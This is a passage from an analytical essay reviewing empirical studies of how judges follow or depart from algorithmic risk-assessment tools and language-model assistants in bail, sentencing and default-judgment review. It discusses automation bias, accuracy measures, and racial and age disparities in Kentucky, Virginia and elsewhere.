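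Some judges openly describe using scores to shield themselves from criticism. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large urban courts in 2022 and 2023, and watched 50 hours of bail hearings in one of those courts. One judge, whom Esthappan calls Hall, admitted to using scores "as a justification to do something that a victim doesn't want us to do". Judges in one county described a rule, named after the local newspaper, that they should avoid any decision that could put them in the paper the next day.

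These judges also set the assessment aside when it didn't suit them. Many opened hearings by announcing that a statistically validated assessment guided their decisions, then introduced exceptions with the word "despite". Esthappan concludes that judges cited scores selectively, often to justify harsher conditions, and faced no political consequences for being harsher than the score suggested.

Selective use is not always cynical. A judge whom Esthappan calls Garcia described a 62-year-old with a tenth of a gram of crack cocaine and a high score. Garcia rejected the recommendation of maximum conditions because it was based on a long criminal history. In another case, which Esthappan watched, Garcia detained a man with a low score because he had carried a gun with an extended magazine, and the tool did not consider weapons. In both cases, Garcia knew what the score covered and departed from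 it for a specific reason. That is much closer to effective freedom than Hall's use of the score as cover. The interviews can't show which kind of judge is more common.

If blame explains much of the effect, a recommendation should push judges in whatever direction its designers choose. Albright cites David Hausman's study of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, where release rates fell by half after the agency stopped its tool from recommending release. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so the two effects are harder to separate than they were under Kentucky's law.

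### Fading and forgotten tools

The effect of a recommendation may not last. Virginia introduced a risk assessment instrument for sentencing in 2003, partly to divert low-risk people from prison. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges often deviated from it and that its influence declined over time, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Esthappan recounts an earlier study by Stevenson, which found that Kentucky judges' use of risk assessments rose sharply, then fell just as sharply when official support waned. Albright's data end two years after the law took effect, so the 50 percent rise is best read as an early effect.

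Stevenson and Doleac also found that age, employment, marital status and race predicted when judges deviated from the recommendations. Age is the most revealing, because following the tool would have lengthened young people's sentences, and judges systematically declined to do so. Young people do reoffend more, so the tool's prediction was not necessarily wrong, but many judges regard youth as a reason for mercy, which a risk score does not take into account. A tool's effect may therefore fade because judges have learned where they disagree with it, or because nobody reminds them to look at it any more.

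Judges can overlook algorithmic recommendations almost completely, as they did in Pennsylvania after the state introduced its Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument in July 2020. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges there, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. Only two of the judges regularly consulted the tool, and neither could recall it ever changing a decision. The commission's own analysis also found no change in the behavior the tool was supposed to influence.

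Distrust of computers was a secondary reason. Years of public criticism had led the commission to strip the tool down until judges saw only a small box on a form. The box read "Additional Information" for low- and high-risk defendants and "NA" for everyone else. The first message meant the judge should consider ordering a background report before sentencing. Judges already had settled habits about these reports, and nearly half found them unhelpful. A report could also take 60 days or more, which a defendant might spend in jail. One judge refused to keep people there for eight more weeks "because some computer program said so".

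Other judges did not know the tool existed. One phoned a supervising judge during the interview to check whether Pruss was right that their county used it. Another was attending an online training session for judges while talking to Pruss, and this kind of divided attention may help explain why judges had not absorbed the commission's training.

Only 17 percent of the judges Pruss approached agreed to talk, and they were probably more interested in risk assessment than most, so use among all judges may have been even lower than the interviews suggested. In a spreadsheet, every case where a Pennsylvania judge did not order a recommended report would look like a deviation. But a judge who never saw the recommendation did not reject it, and so had no effective freedom to deviate.

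### Automation bias

Legal scholars have worried more about the opposite failure, automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi think the evidence should ease that worry. Their review finds that field studies do "not suggest over-reliance" or show judges treating automated systems as shortcuts. Judges override recommendations frequently, the effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions are modest at most, and in Virginia the influence shrank as judges got used to the tool. Laboratory work has had similar results. In one experiment with members of the public, participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's.

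This is good evidence that judges do not leave their decisions entirely to algorithms, but weaker evidence about how carefully they check the recommendations they accept.

A judge who rejects 30 of 100 recommendations may still accept the other 70 without scrutiny. Agreement rates therefore don't measure what matters, which is how judges respond when the tool is wrong.

Some older evidence bears on that test. In a 2012 study that Albright cites, Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl examined sentencing guidelines, which turn the facts of a case into a suggested sentence. Officials sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in working out the suggestion. Although these were human errors in applying simple guidelines, judges' sentences moved with the mistaken figure when it was too high or too low.

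Time pressure probably makes such errors harder to catch. Hearings in the four courts Esthappan studied most often lasted about five minutes. A judge whom Esthappan calls Brown said that he normally tries to work out why a score is high. But when he is in a hurry, he opens the file at the page with the score, because "I don't have time to go through all the file".

The word "modest" is also a poor fit for Kentucky, where a recommendation increased lenient decisions by half. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review does not cite Albright's study. The two can be partly reconciled, because a new statute backed Kentucky's recommendation, whereas many tools are backed only by a manual. But Kentucky's judges may not have been showing automation bias. They may have followed the recommendation to protect themselves, and if so, better training in how algorithms fail would do little to change that.

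Dyevre and Shahvaroughi acknowledge limits to their conclusion. They note that nearly all the good research covers a few American tools, and their review leaves out document drafting. They call for more studies that follow judges over time.

### Judges with language models

Most tests of language models in law have the model decide a case in place of a judge. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Judge AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent regardless of how sympathetic the defendant seemed, while the judges were swayed by sympathy. This difference suggests where a judge might want to deviate from a model's draft, but it can't show whether the judge would do so.

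*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested JudgeGPT, a chatbot the researchers built with Pakistan's judiciary. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 129,000 Pakistani rulings and statutes. The researchers randomly divided 1,559 Pakistani trial judges, about half the national total, into three groups. One group of 1,197 got the chatbot and six lectures on using it, including how to check for invented citations. A second group of 180 got the chatbot and a general course on technology and law. The remaining 182 took only the general course.

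Training greatly increased the number of prompts judges submitted. Those who took the specific course submitted about 212 each, compared with about 25 for those who took only the general one. Training also led them to make fewer open-ended legal queries, where errors are hard to spot, and more requests to improve or summarize text.

Courts with more of the specially trained judges also resolved more cases. A district where about a fifth of judges had the chatbot and the training resolved 1,848 more cases a year than it otherwise would have, or 6.3 percent more. Appeals per resolved case fell very slightly. Rulings from judges with the chatbot contained more text that detection software classified as AI-generated, although the increase for the specially trained group could be due to chance.

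The quality of the rulings does not seem to have declined. Mehmood and colleagues used a language model to compare each judge's rulings from before and after the trial began. The model rated the later rulings better in about 59 percent of comparisons for the specially trained judges, against 42 percent for judges without the chatbot. Its ratings may be biased toward prose that another language model has polished, but two Pakistani lawyers who compared rulings without knowing which was which agreed with the model 71 percent of the time, almost as often as they agreed with each other.

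None of these measures shows how often a judge accepted a wrong answer. Appeals are a weak substitute, since a litigant may lack the money to appeal or may never notice that a case summary left something out. Reversals by higher courts would be better evidence, but Mehmood and colleagues expect those to take years. The results on cases and appeals also cover only one year after the trial began.

JudgeGPT also differs from a bail tool in that it answers whatever the judge asks, so most exchanges contain no official recommendation to deviate from. A judge who asks for clearer wording keeps control of the result, but one who asks how to decide the case gets something like a recommendation, which only the chat log records. Researchers could count deviations in Kentucky from court files, but in Pakistan they would have to read the judges' conversations with JudgeGPT.

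An experiment in California measured how law students, rather than judges, respond to a language model's mistakes. Los Angeles County's main trial court receives up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgments in debt cases, in which the creditor can win because the debtor never responded. Court attorneys have about four minutes to check each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) built an assistant that marks each requirement as satisfied or not and quotes the supporting passage from the file. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review real cases with or without it.

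Students with the assistant were about 5 percentage points more accurate and worked about a quarter faster. They caught most of its mistakes but accepted some on requirements that students working alone had judged correctly, which is automation bias. The gains from correct recommendations outweighed these small losses.

The assistant was unusually easy to check. Worledge and colleagues chose to show quotations because earlier research had found that free-form explanations can make people rely more on wrong answers, while evidence that users can verify tends to have the opposite effect. A draft ruling is mostly free-form explanation. A reader can also find the page where a creditor's papers state the date of the last payment, but no page settles whether Sam deserves a second chance. The students' success is therefore encouraging for checklists but much weaker evidence about drafts.

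The students also had ten minutes per case, more than twice what the court's attorneys get, which probably gave them a better chance of noticing errors. But overworked courts don't check everything carefully now. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had granted every one, including six with defects that should have prevented any judgment.

Court records covering thousands of real bail decisions show that judges often depart from the recommendations of bail scores. For language models, researchers have only one large trial, which did not count accepted errors, and a smaller one that did, with students as participants. It would therefore be premature to extend Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's reassurance to judges who work from AI drafts. The natural next experiment is to plant errors in drafts and count how many judges sign them, but its design would need care. *Evaluating Prediction-based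 Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models how a trial can itself alter judges' responses, for example through the choice of which cases come with a recommendation. A judge who receives an AI draft in every case for a year may read the last one very differently from the first.

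## Whether deviations improve decisions

A judge who overrules a bail tool may be correcting its mistake or making a new one. If new mistakes are more common, there is a serious argument for restricting judges' freedom to deviate:

1. The tool predicts misconduct better than most judges do.
2. When most judges deviate, they therefore make decisions less accurate on average.
3. Inaccurate decisions harm people, either by jailing someone harmless or by releasing someone who goes on to commit a crime.
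4. So the law should restrict deviation.

This argument would apply as well to a paper checklist as to a computer program. Someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail could also accept it, because better predictions let a court release more people without increasing crime.

### Unseen outcomes and mixed aims

Testing whether judges' deviations improve decisions is hard because researchers can see only what released defendants do. If a judge jails someone until trial, nobody learns whether that person would have come to court. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them get into trouble. The tool would also have released 80, but ten of those are people the judge jailed. Researchers can't know how many of those ten would have gotten into trouble, so they can't calculate the tool's total to compare with the judge's 12.

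Estimating how jailed defendants would have behaved if released from the behavior of released defendants with the same score is unreliable. The judge may have jailed them for a good reason that the score leaves out, such as a threat to a witness. In that case they were more dangerous than their scores suggest, and the estimate would make the tool look better than it is.

The other problem is that judges may have aims besides prediction. If a judge gives a 19-year-old a light sentence out of mercy and the teenager reoffends, it would be a mistake to count the sentence as a failed prediction, because the judge may have foreseen the risk and accepted it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, using economists' terms, call the problem of unseen outcomes the selective label problem and the problem of mixed aims the omitted payoff problem. The best studies handle the first with some kind of random assignment.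 They mostly avoid the second by studying bail, where the law often limits judges mostly to considering risk.

### How accurate the tools are

Researchers usually report a tool's accuracy as its AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the tool gave a higher score to a randomly chosen defendant who later got into trouble than to a randomly chosen defendant who did not, with ties counting as half. Tossing a coin would score 0.5, and a perfect tool would score 1.

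(The obvious alternative, the share of correct predictions, can be badly misleading. If only 5 percent of people reoffend, a tool that predicts that nobody ever will is right 95 percent of the time.)

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.73. For nine tools used in sentencing, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in studies of more than 500 people. A typical pretrial tool therefore ranks about two out of three pairs of defendants correctly, which is clearly better than chance but leaves plenty of room for a well-informed judge to improve on the tool.

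The AUC measures only how well a tool ranks people by risk, so a tool could score well while overstating everyone's risk, and few studies check for this. The outcome being predicted is often a new arrest, which depends partly on how many police officers are on the streets. An AUC of 0.65 may be poor or impressive, depending on how well judges predict outcomes in the same cases.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) is the best-known attempt to answer this question. It trained a machine learning model on bail cases and simulated what would have happened if the model had chosen whom to release. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9 percent. The first figure assumes the same number of people in jail and the second assumes no more crime, so a city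 could not have had both gains in full. "Crime" here mostly meant missing court.

Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges put too much weight on the current charge. They tended to release risky people who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Stricter judges drew their extra detainees from the whole range of predicted risk instead of jailing the next-riskiest defendants.

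The study supports the premise that a good model can predict better than judges, but the support is weaker than its headline figures imply. Ashesh Rambachan later reanalyzed the same data with weaker assumptions about judges' goals and estimated that at least 20 percent of the judges made systematic errors in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' mistaken decisions with an algorithm's improved results. Replacing every decision had mixed results, which depended on the weight given to each kind of error. The judges never saw the model's predictions, so the study could not measure what happens when a judge sees a recommendation and rejects it.

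### Judges and the tool at equal release rates

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) is the closest test of deviations themselves. It reports that 90 percent of judges did worse than the tool when they deviated from its recommendations, and 10 percent did better. Their 2023 working paper reports the same main results and sets out the method and detailed figures.

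The study covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city had its own tool, similar to the PSA, which scored each defendant's risk of missing a hearing and risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6. It recommended detention for everyone with a new-arrest score of 6 and release for everyone else. Judges deviated from the recommendation in 18 percent of cases. They detained 12 percent of the defendants it recommended releasing and released 54 percent of those it recommended detaining.

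A judge who releases fewer people will usually see less misconduct, even if the judge is poor at predicting it. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the tool at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who released 83 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the judge had instead released the 83 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who accepts the tool's ranking but releases more people than it recommends does as well as the tool on this measure, because it counts only disagreements about who is riskier than whom.

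The tool would have released some people whom the judge jailed, so the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved. Defendants went before whichever judge was on shift, so their assignment was close to random. For each score cut-off, Angelova and colleagues plotted the judges on a graph, with the share of people below the cut-off whom each judge released along the bottom and the misconduct rate among those released up the side. They drew a line through the points and extended it to 100 percent. The height of the line there estimates what the misconduct rate would have been if judges had released everyone below the cut-off.

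On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under judges' decisions than it would have been under the tool's. The table applies the study's averages to 1,000 defendants.

| Per 1,000 defendants | Judges | Tool, same release rate | Releasing everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 830 | 830 | 1,000 |
| Released, then missed court or arrested again | 132 | 112 | 147 |
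| Misconduct rate among released people | 15.9% | 13.5% | 14.7% |
| Jailed, but would have caused no trouble | 155 | 135 | 0 |

So the judges' choices led to misconduct by 20 more people per 1,000 defendants, not 24. Both columns show 830 people released, so each additional person who commits misconduct after release takes the place of someone who would not have. The judges therefore also jailed 20 more people unnecessarily. The premise about harm is stronger than it first appears, because the same weak predictions hurt both the public and defendants.

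The last column shows why the rate's denominator matters. Angelova and colleagues correctly point out that the city could have lowered its misconduct rate by releasing everyone, but the number of people who missed court or were arrested would have risen from 132 to 147.

### Worse than chance?

The study's most striking claim is that 69 percent of judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. This claim is much less reliable than the comparison between judges and the tool.

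In the table, about 9 percent of the people judges jailed (15 of 170) would have got into trouble, compared with 16 percent of those they released. That would be surprising, because about 42 percent of the jailed group had the highest risk score for new arrests, against 10 percent of those released. Judges may have chosen that badly, or the extended line may end too low. Raising the estimate for all defendants by its standard error, one percentage point, would put the jailed group at about 15 percent, and judges would then be doing about as well as chance. Angelova and colleagues also tried another way of drawing the line, which puts the jailed group at about 2 percent, and that is very hard to believe.

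The estimated share of judges who did worse than chance was 20 percent when the researchers counted only missed hearings and 92 percent when they counted only new violent arrests. Even in the main analysis, the margin of error was about 28 percentage points either way.

The share of judges who did worse than the tool was far more stable, between 74 and 98 percent in every version. It was 91 percent when each kind of misconduct was weighted by its harm to society, so that an assault counted for more than a missed hearing. This comparison is more stable partly because it needs less guesswork. Judges had released 88 percent of the people whom the tool would have released, so court records show how most of them behaved once free. In this city, then, there is good evidence that most judges' deviations made predictions worse, but not that flipping a coin would have worked better.

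### What the better judges did

The 10 percent show that a person using a tool can do better than the tool alone. To learn what set such judges apart, Angelova and colleagues compared a somewhat larger group, the judges most likely to be good, with the rest. The better judges deviated about as often as the others. Experience, party and having a law degree did not predict which judges were in the better group. The only trait that did was past police work, and judges with that background were less likely to be in the group.

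One test suggests that the difference lay in how judges used facts outside the score. Researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only information the tool also had, then compared the judges with their imitations. The better judges outperformed their imitations, which suggests that their extra knowledge helped them. The other judges did worse than their imitations, as would be expected if the extra knowledge mostly distracted them.

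The weaker judges, for example, were much harder on people with out-of-state addresses, although such addresses were weak predictors of risk. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, their release rate for the unrelated defendants who came next fell by 5.6 percentage points. The better judges' rate barely changed, although the difference between the groups falls just short of conventional statistical significance. The better judges also set money bail less often and used drug treatment and supervision more. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better judges reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money.

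These findings fit the earlier point that the value of a deviation depends on the judge's reasons for it. But these judges worked in conditions that made good reasons hard to find. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, without hearing from the defendant or either lawyer. The hearing generally took less than five minutes, and the prosecutor was almost never there. Judges who had heard from two prepared lawyers might have done better, but the study can't show this.

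### The Dane County trial

Angelova and colleagues compared the decisions of judges who had an algorithmic tool with the tool's own recommendations, so they could not tell whether the same judges would have done better or worse without the tool. A randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, was the first to test this in a real court.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports a trial in which court staff calculated the PSA for every case. They gave the judge a printout of the scores, the recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. The judge always had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes the lawyers added details about the defendant's job, family or record. The results are based on interim data from 1,891 arrests in the first year of the trial, which ran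 for two and a half years.

The judge had to choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a written promise to return. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report that the judge's choice matched the recommendation in 75.5 percent of cases with the printout and 69.9 percent without it. Seeing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The 70 percent that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give as the rate at which judges follow the tool is the rate at which the judge agreed with the recommendation without having seen it. The judge required cash bail in roughly a quarter of cases, with or without the printout.

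To see whether these few changes made decisions more accurate, Ben-Michael and colleagues counted two kinds of error: requiring cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and releasing someone on a signature who then gets into trouble. Needless bail can't be observed in individual cases, but random assignment makes it possible to compare its frequency with and without the printout, because the two halves of the trial should contain the same share of harmless people. If the judge releases 620 harmless people per 1,000 on a signature with the printout and 600 without it, then the printout group must have 20 fewer harmless people per 1,000 facing cash bail, however many harmless people there are in total.

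The printout made no significant difference to either error, and it did not make the judge noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated how the tool would have done on its own. No court let it decide alone, so they could only calculate upper and lower limits, but these were narrow enough to be useful. The tool was harsher than the judge. It recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases and would have imposed it needlessly on many more people. When the outcome measured was new violent arrests, it also made more errors overall. A language model in the judge's place also did worse than the judge, though the paper dates from 2024 and models have improved a lot since.

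### Why the two studies disagree

The tool did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city but worse than the judge in Dane County. Much of this difference may come from how the researchers compared them. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the tool to match each judge's release rate, so they tested how well it ranked defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the tool's recommendations unchanged, and those also depended on the risk level at which the county chose to recommend cash bail. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail too often if that level is set too low.

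How often is too often depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues add up the errors as

missed misconduct + *w* × needless cash bail,

where *w* is the harm of one needless bail compared with one missed case of misconduct. Suppose that for every 1,000 defendants the tool misses 60 cases of misconduct and imposes 250 needless bails, while the judge misses 100 and imposes 150. (These numbers are invented.) If both errors are equally bad, *w* is 1, and the judge wins by 250 to 310. If a needless bail is only a fifth as bad, the tool wins by 110 to 130. They tie when *w* is 0.4. Imai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from the real data, that the recommendations might be needlessly severe unless the county considers a new crime costly enough.

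Statistics cannot determine *w*. It may differ between defendants, since one person can pay $500 the same afternoon while another loses a job waiting in jail.

Other explanations are possible. The cities used different tools, and judges in Dane County sometimes had help from lawyers at the hearing. Cash bail also differs from detention, because some people pay it. With only two places to compare, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

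### Whether restriction follows

For bail in the mid-Atlantic city, the argument's premises are fairly well supported. The working paper estimates that the better group of judges cut misconduct by 1.5 percentage points compared with the tool, while the rest raised it by 3.5 points. The rest also heard almost four times as many cases. Forcing every judge to follow the tool's ranking would therefore have lost the better judges' contribution but still reduced misconduct on average.

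A court that restricted only its weaker judges would misclassify some of them. Past performance predicts future performance to some extent, but Angelova and colleagues warn that their estimates are generally too imprecise to identify how well any individual judge does. Courts might do better to teach judges which facts are worth considering. Angelova and colleagues suggest telling judges not to set money bail without looking at what the defendant can afford, and giving them regular feedback on the people they released.

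The argument for restricting deviations is weaker elsewhere. In Dane County, making the recommendation binding would have raised the use of cash bail from about 25 to 36 percent of cases, with no sign of greater accuracy. It would have bound judges to the county's policy as well as to the tool's prediction.

The averages also come from tools that were working properly. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examines a faulty tool that a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, used to help staff decide which calls to investigate. The tool scored each call from 1 to 20, but a glitch fed it wrong information, often zeros where a family had a record, so some families got the wrong score. Most of the errors were small.

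Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, although they didn't know about the glitch. This was true even for the highest scores, where they needed a supervisor's approval to close a case without investigating. They could recognize the problem cases because they had the caller's story and the family's records. A judge with a five-minute hearing and only the tool's own report might not have noticed anything wrong. The result comes from outside the courts, but it suggests that deviations which slightly reduce accuracy in ordinary years may still be worthwhile because they can correct errors when the software fails. This benefit may not be visible in a comparison of averages.

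This evidence makes it reasonable to discourage a bail judge from jailing people with low risk scores on a hunch about their address, but it is no reason to stop the judge from correcting a false record or deciding that the county demands cash bail too readily.

### From bail to sentencing

Angelova and colleagues could judge decisions by misconduct alone because judges in the city they studied were legally required to consider nothing else. They note that in sentencing, by contrast, judges may pursue several aims, and a tool may measure only some of them. A court sentencing Sam would have to consider how serious the theft was and what Sam deserves for it, as well as whether Sam will steal again.

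In Virginia, the deviations that spared young people longer sentences look like mistakes if judged purely as predictions, though they may have been right as acts of mercy. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Stevenson and Doleac estimated that following the tool's advice to divert low-risk people from prison would have shortened sentences and reduced imprisonment, but slightly increased reoffending. The estimate assumes that imprisoned people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Even if it is exactly right, whether judges should have followed the advice depends on how one weighs less imprisonment against slightly more reoffending.

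Some sentencing aims can't be tested against the defendant's later conduct. The Malaysian magistrate Jessica Ombou Kakayun sentenced Denis Modili to two months more than the algorithm recommended, to deter other people from using drugs. Modili's own conduct afterward has no bearing on whether that was a good decision.

Imai and colleagues point out that some jurisdictions require judges setting bail to consider only the risk of a missed hearing, while others add the risk of new crime, and that Wisconsin's law also mentions ties to the community. A judge who may consider only missed hearings makes no legal error by releasing someone who is likely to come to court but also likely to be arrested again. That release would still be a mistake if judged by the tool's score for new arrests.

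Often no later event can show whether a judge was right to depart from a language model's draft ruling. If a contract is void in the draft and the judge decides that it is valid, there is no equivalent of a missed hearing or new arrest to check against. Other lawyers can assess the reasoning, but they may disagree. Researchers could still count invented citations and overlooked evidence, which are errors whatever one thinks of the result.

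## Equal treatment when judges deviate

A judge who deviates can improve one decision and still treat the next defendant unfairly. Suppose Sam and another defendant, Lee, have identical scores, and the county's grid puts both on level 3 supervision. The judge releases Sam on a simple promise to return, because Sam started a job last month, and puts Lee on level 3. Lee might object that like cases should be treated alike, which a court can most easily guarantee by always following the grid. Sam might reply that their cases only looked alike because the grid ignores employment, and that equality means judging each person on their own facts.

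A judge who deviates from the grid disagrees with its designers, who decided in advance which facts make two cases alike. If the judge deviates because Sam has just found work, this is compatible with equality as long as the judge would do the same for anyone with a new job. If Lee had also just found work and nobody asked about it, Sam benefited from a rule that the judge never applied to Lee.

It is rarely possible to tell from a single ruling how the judge would have treated someone else, and judges differ widely. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) found that, of the low-risk offenders Virginia's sentencing tool recommended diverting, the strictest judges diverted about 20 percent and the most lenient almost 70 percent. In Kentucky, some judges released more than 70 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, while others hardly ever did. A binding rule would end these differences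 between judges, but it would also stop Sam's judge from considering the job.

### Race and bail in Kentucky

The lottery would be easier to defend if bad luck fell evenly on everyone. To see whether it did, Albright repeated the before-and-after comparison of Kentucky's 2011 bail law separately for white and Black defendants. The analysis covers about 142,000 decisions and appears in the March 2024 version of the paper. (The outline of the 2025 version no longer includes it.)

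| | White | Black | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money bail, if judges had always followed the risk levels | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 |
| No money bail, actual decisions after the law | 46.0% | 36.7% | 9.3 |
| Increase due to the law, low and moderate risk | 17.5 points | 9.4 points | about 8 |

The gap in the first row is due to the scores. Black defendants averaged 6.4 points on the 24-point scale and white defendants 5.3, mostly because more of the Black defendants had missed hearings or been convicted of felonies or violent crimes. The second row, taken from Albright's slides, shows a much larger gap, which suggests that judges rejected the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants.

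The third row is the best evidence because it compares changes over time. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races avoided money bail about equally often. Afterward, white defendants were about 10 percentage points more likely to avoid it, and the gap appeared between people with identical scores. The recommendation created this gap even though it was the same for both races. High-risk defendants, who got no recommendation, showed no consistent racial gap in either period.

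Most of the disparity arose because judges with a larger share of Black defendants responded less to the recommendation for all defendants. Little of it seems to come from judges treating the Black and white defendants in front of them differently. When Albright allowed the response to the law to vary by judge, the racial gap shrank by 75 percent, and what remained could have been due to chance. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful more than 30 percent are. For every 10 percentage point increase in the Black share of a judge's defendants, the judge's response to the law was about 4 points weaker.

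The reason is unknown. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from political criticism in racially mixed places, where the public may scrutinize lenient decisions more closely. But the relationship is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for whether a county is rural, so some other difference between urban and rural counties could be responsible. Even if each Kentucky judge had treated Black and white defendants equally, Black defendants would still have gained about half as much from the law.

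### Race and age in Virginia

In Virginia, by contrast, the racial gap existed largely within individual judges' courtrooms. Stevenson and Doleac (2023), in an *Online Appendix* to their published article, compared the sentences of people with the same risk score in the tool's first two years. Black defendants received sentences about 27 percent longer than others with the same score. Some of that reflected the offense, and the gap fell to 15 percent among people for whom the state's sentencing guidelines also recommended the same sentence. Comparing only defendants before the same judge reduced it to 12 percent. (The percentages here are conversions from the logarithms in the appendix.)

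One possible defense is that the score understated Black defendants' risk and judges noticed. Stevenson and Doleac tested this by building a second prediction of reconviction that included race and accounting for it as well, but the gap didn't shrink. This doesn't prove that race caused the longer sentences, because the data leave out factors such as the quality of the defense lawyer, and prosecutors also influence sentences.

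Judges' leniency toward young defendants had a larger effect. Among defendants with the same score, guidelines and judge, those under 23 received sentences about 23 percent shorter than those of older defendants. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, an American legal charity, the tool added 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for having been incarcerated five or more times as an adult.

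Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, used offenders whom the tool did not cover as a comparison group and estimated that its introduction raised young people's chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older people's. If judges had followed every recommendation, the increase would have been 15 points, so their deviations prevented nearly three-quarters of it.

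Shorter sentences for young defendants are easier to reconcile with equal treatment than longer sentences for Black defendants. There are the usual reasons for mercy toward the young, and older people were once young too, so leniency based on age doesn't permanently favor one group of people over another. Neither argument could justify a difference by race.

Stevenson and Doleac's simulations suggest that Virginia would not have reduced racial inequality by making the tool binding. Full compliance would have raised Black defendants' chance of incarceration by 3.7 percentage points relative to white defendants', because Black defendants had higher scores. That estimate becomes statistically insignificant if full compliance means a short jail term, instead of none, for low-risk people facing prison, but even then there is no sign that a binding rule would have helped. In Kentucky, by contrast,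 a binding rule would have cut the racial gap from 9.3 percentage points to 3.3.

The tool's introduction in Virginia produced no detectable change in racial disparities statewide, although the data can't rule out a 12 percent relative increase in Black defendants' sentences. In the courts that responded most to the tool, those sentences rose by about 17 percent relative to white defendants', partly because of Black defendants' higher scores and partly because judges were more often lenient with high-scoring defendants who were white. Stevenson and Doleac call the result a red flag but hesitate to generalize from it, since those judges may be unusual in other ways.

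### When the tool itself is biased

In all these comparisons, people with the same score count as alike. Critics of risk assessment reply that the score may already be unfair, because arrests and convictions depend on whom the police stop and whom prosecutors charge. Pruss reports that Pennsylvania's sentencing commission changed its tool to predict reconviction instead of rearrest after witnesses objected that racial profiling distorts arrest figures. If the score is unfair, deviating from it can be a remedy. Pruss cites a study of child-neglect screening in Pennsylvania in which staff decisions led to a smaller gap between Black and white children than the algorithm alone would have produced.

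But a judge who wants to correct a biased tool has to decide what counts as unbiased. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants in a Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had wrongly rated about 45 percent of Black defendants as higher-risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The developer answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both described real features of the tool, but a tool normally can't meet both standards at once.

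Suppose a tool flags people as high-risk in two groups of 100. In group A, 50 people would get into trouble if released, and in group B, 20 would. In each group, the tool correctly flags 80 percent of these people and wrongly flags 20 percent of the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would get into trouble | 50 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Harmless | 50 | 80 |
| Wrongly flagged | 10 | 16 |
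| Share of flags that are correct | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The error rates are equal, but a flag means much less in group B. To make it as reliable there as in group A while still catching 16 people, the tool could wrongly flag only four of group B's harmless people. That is 5 percent of them, compared with 20 percent in group A, so the error rates are no longer equal. In general,

share of harmless people flagged = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*,

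where *p* is the share of the group who would get into trouble (the base rate), *v* is the share of flags that are correct and *c* is the share of troublemakers caught. If *v* and *c* are the same in both groups and *p* differs, the left side has to differ too. The exceptions are groups with equal base rates and tools that never wrongly flag anyone.

A judge can't avoid this problem by deviating. The version of the tool whose flags are equally reliable for both groups wrongly flags four times as large a share of harmless people in group A as in group B. A judge troubled by this might release half of group A's 50 flagged defendants, without knowing which are harmless. On average, this would free five harmless people and 20 who will get into trouble. A flagged person in group B would then be twice as likely to be detained as a flagged person in group A, although both pose the same risk. The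 judge may still be right to do this if the base rates reflect biased policing, but that can't be determined from the numbers alone, and United States law may not allow it.

### What equal protection law can reach

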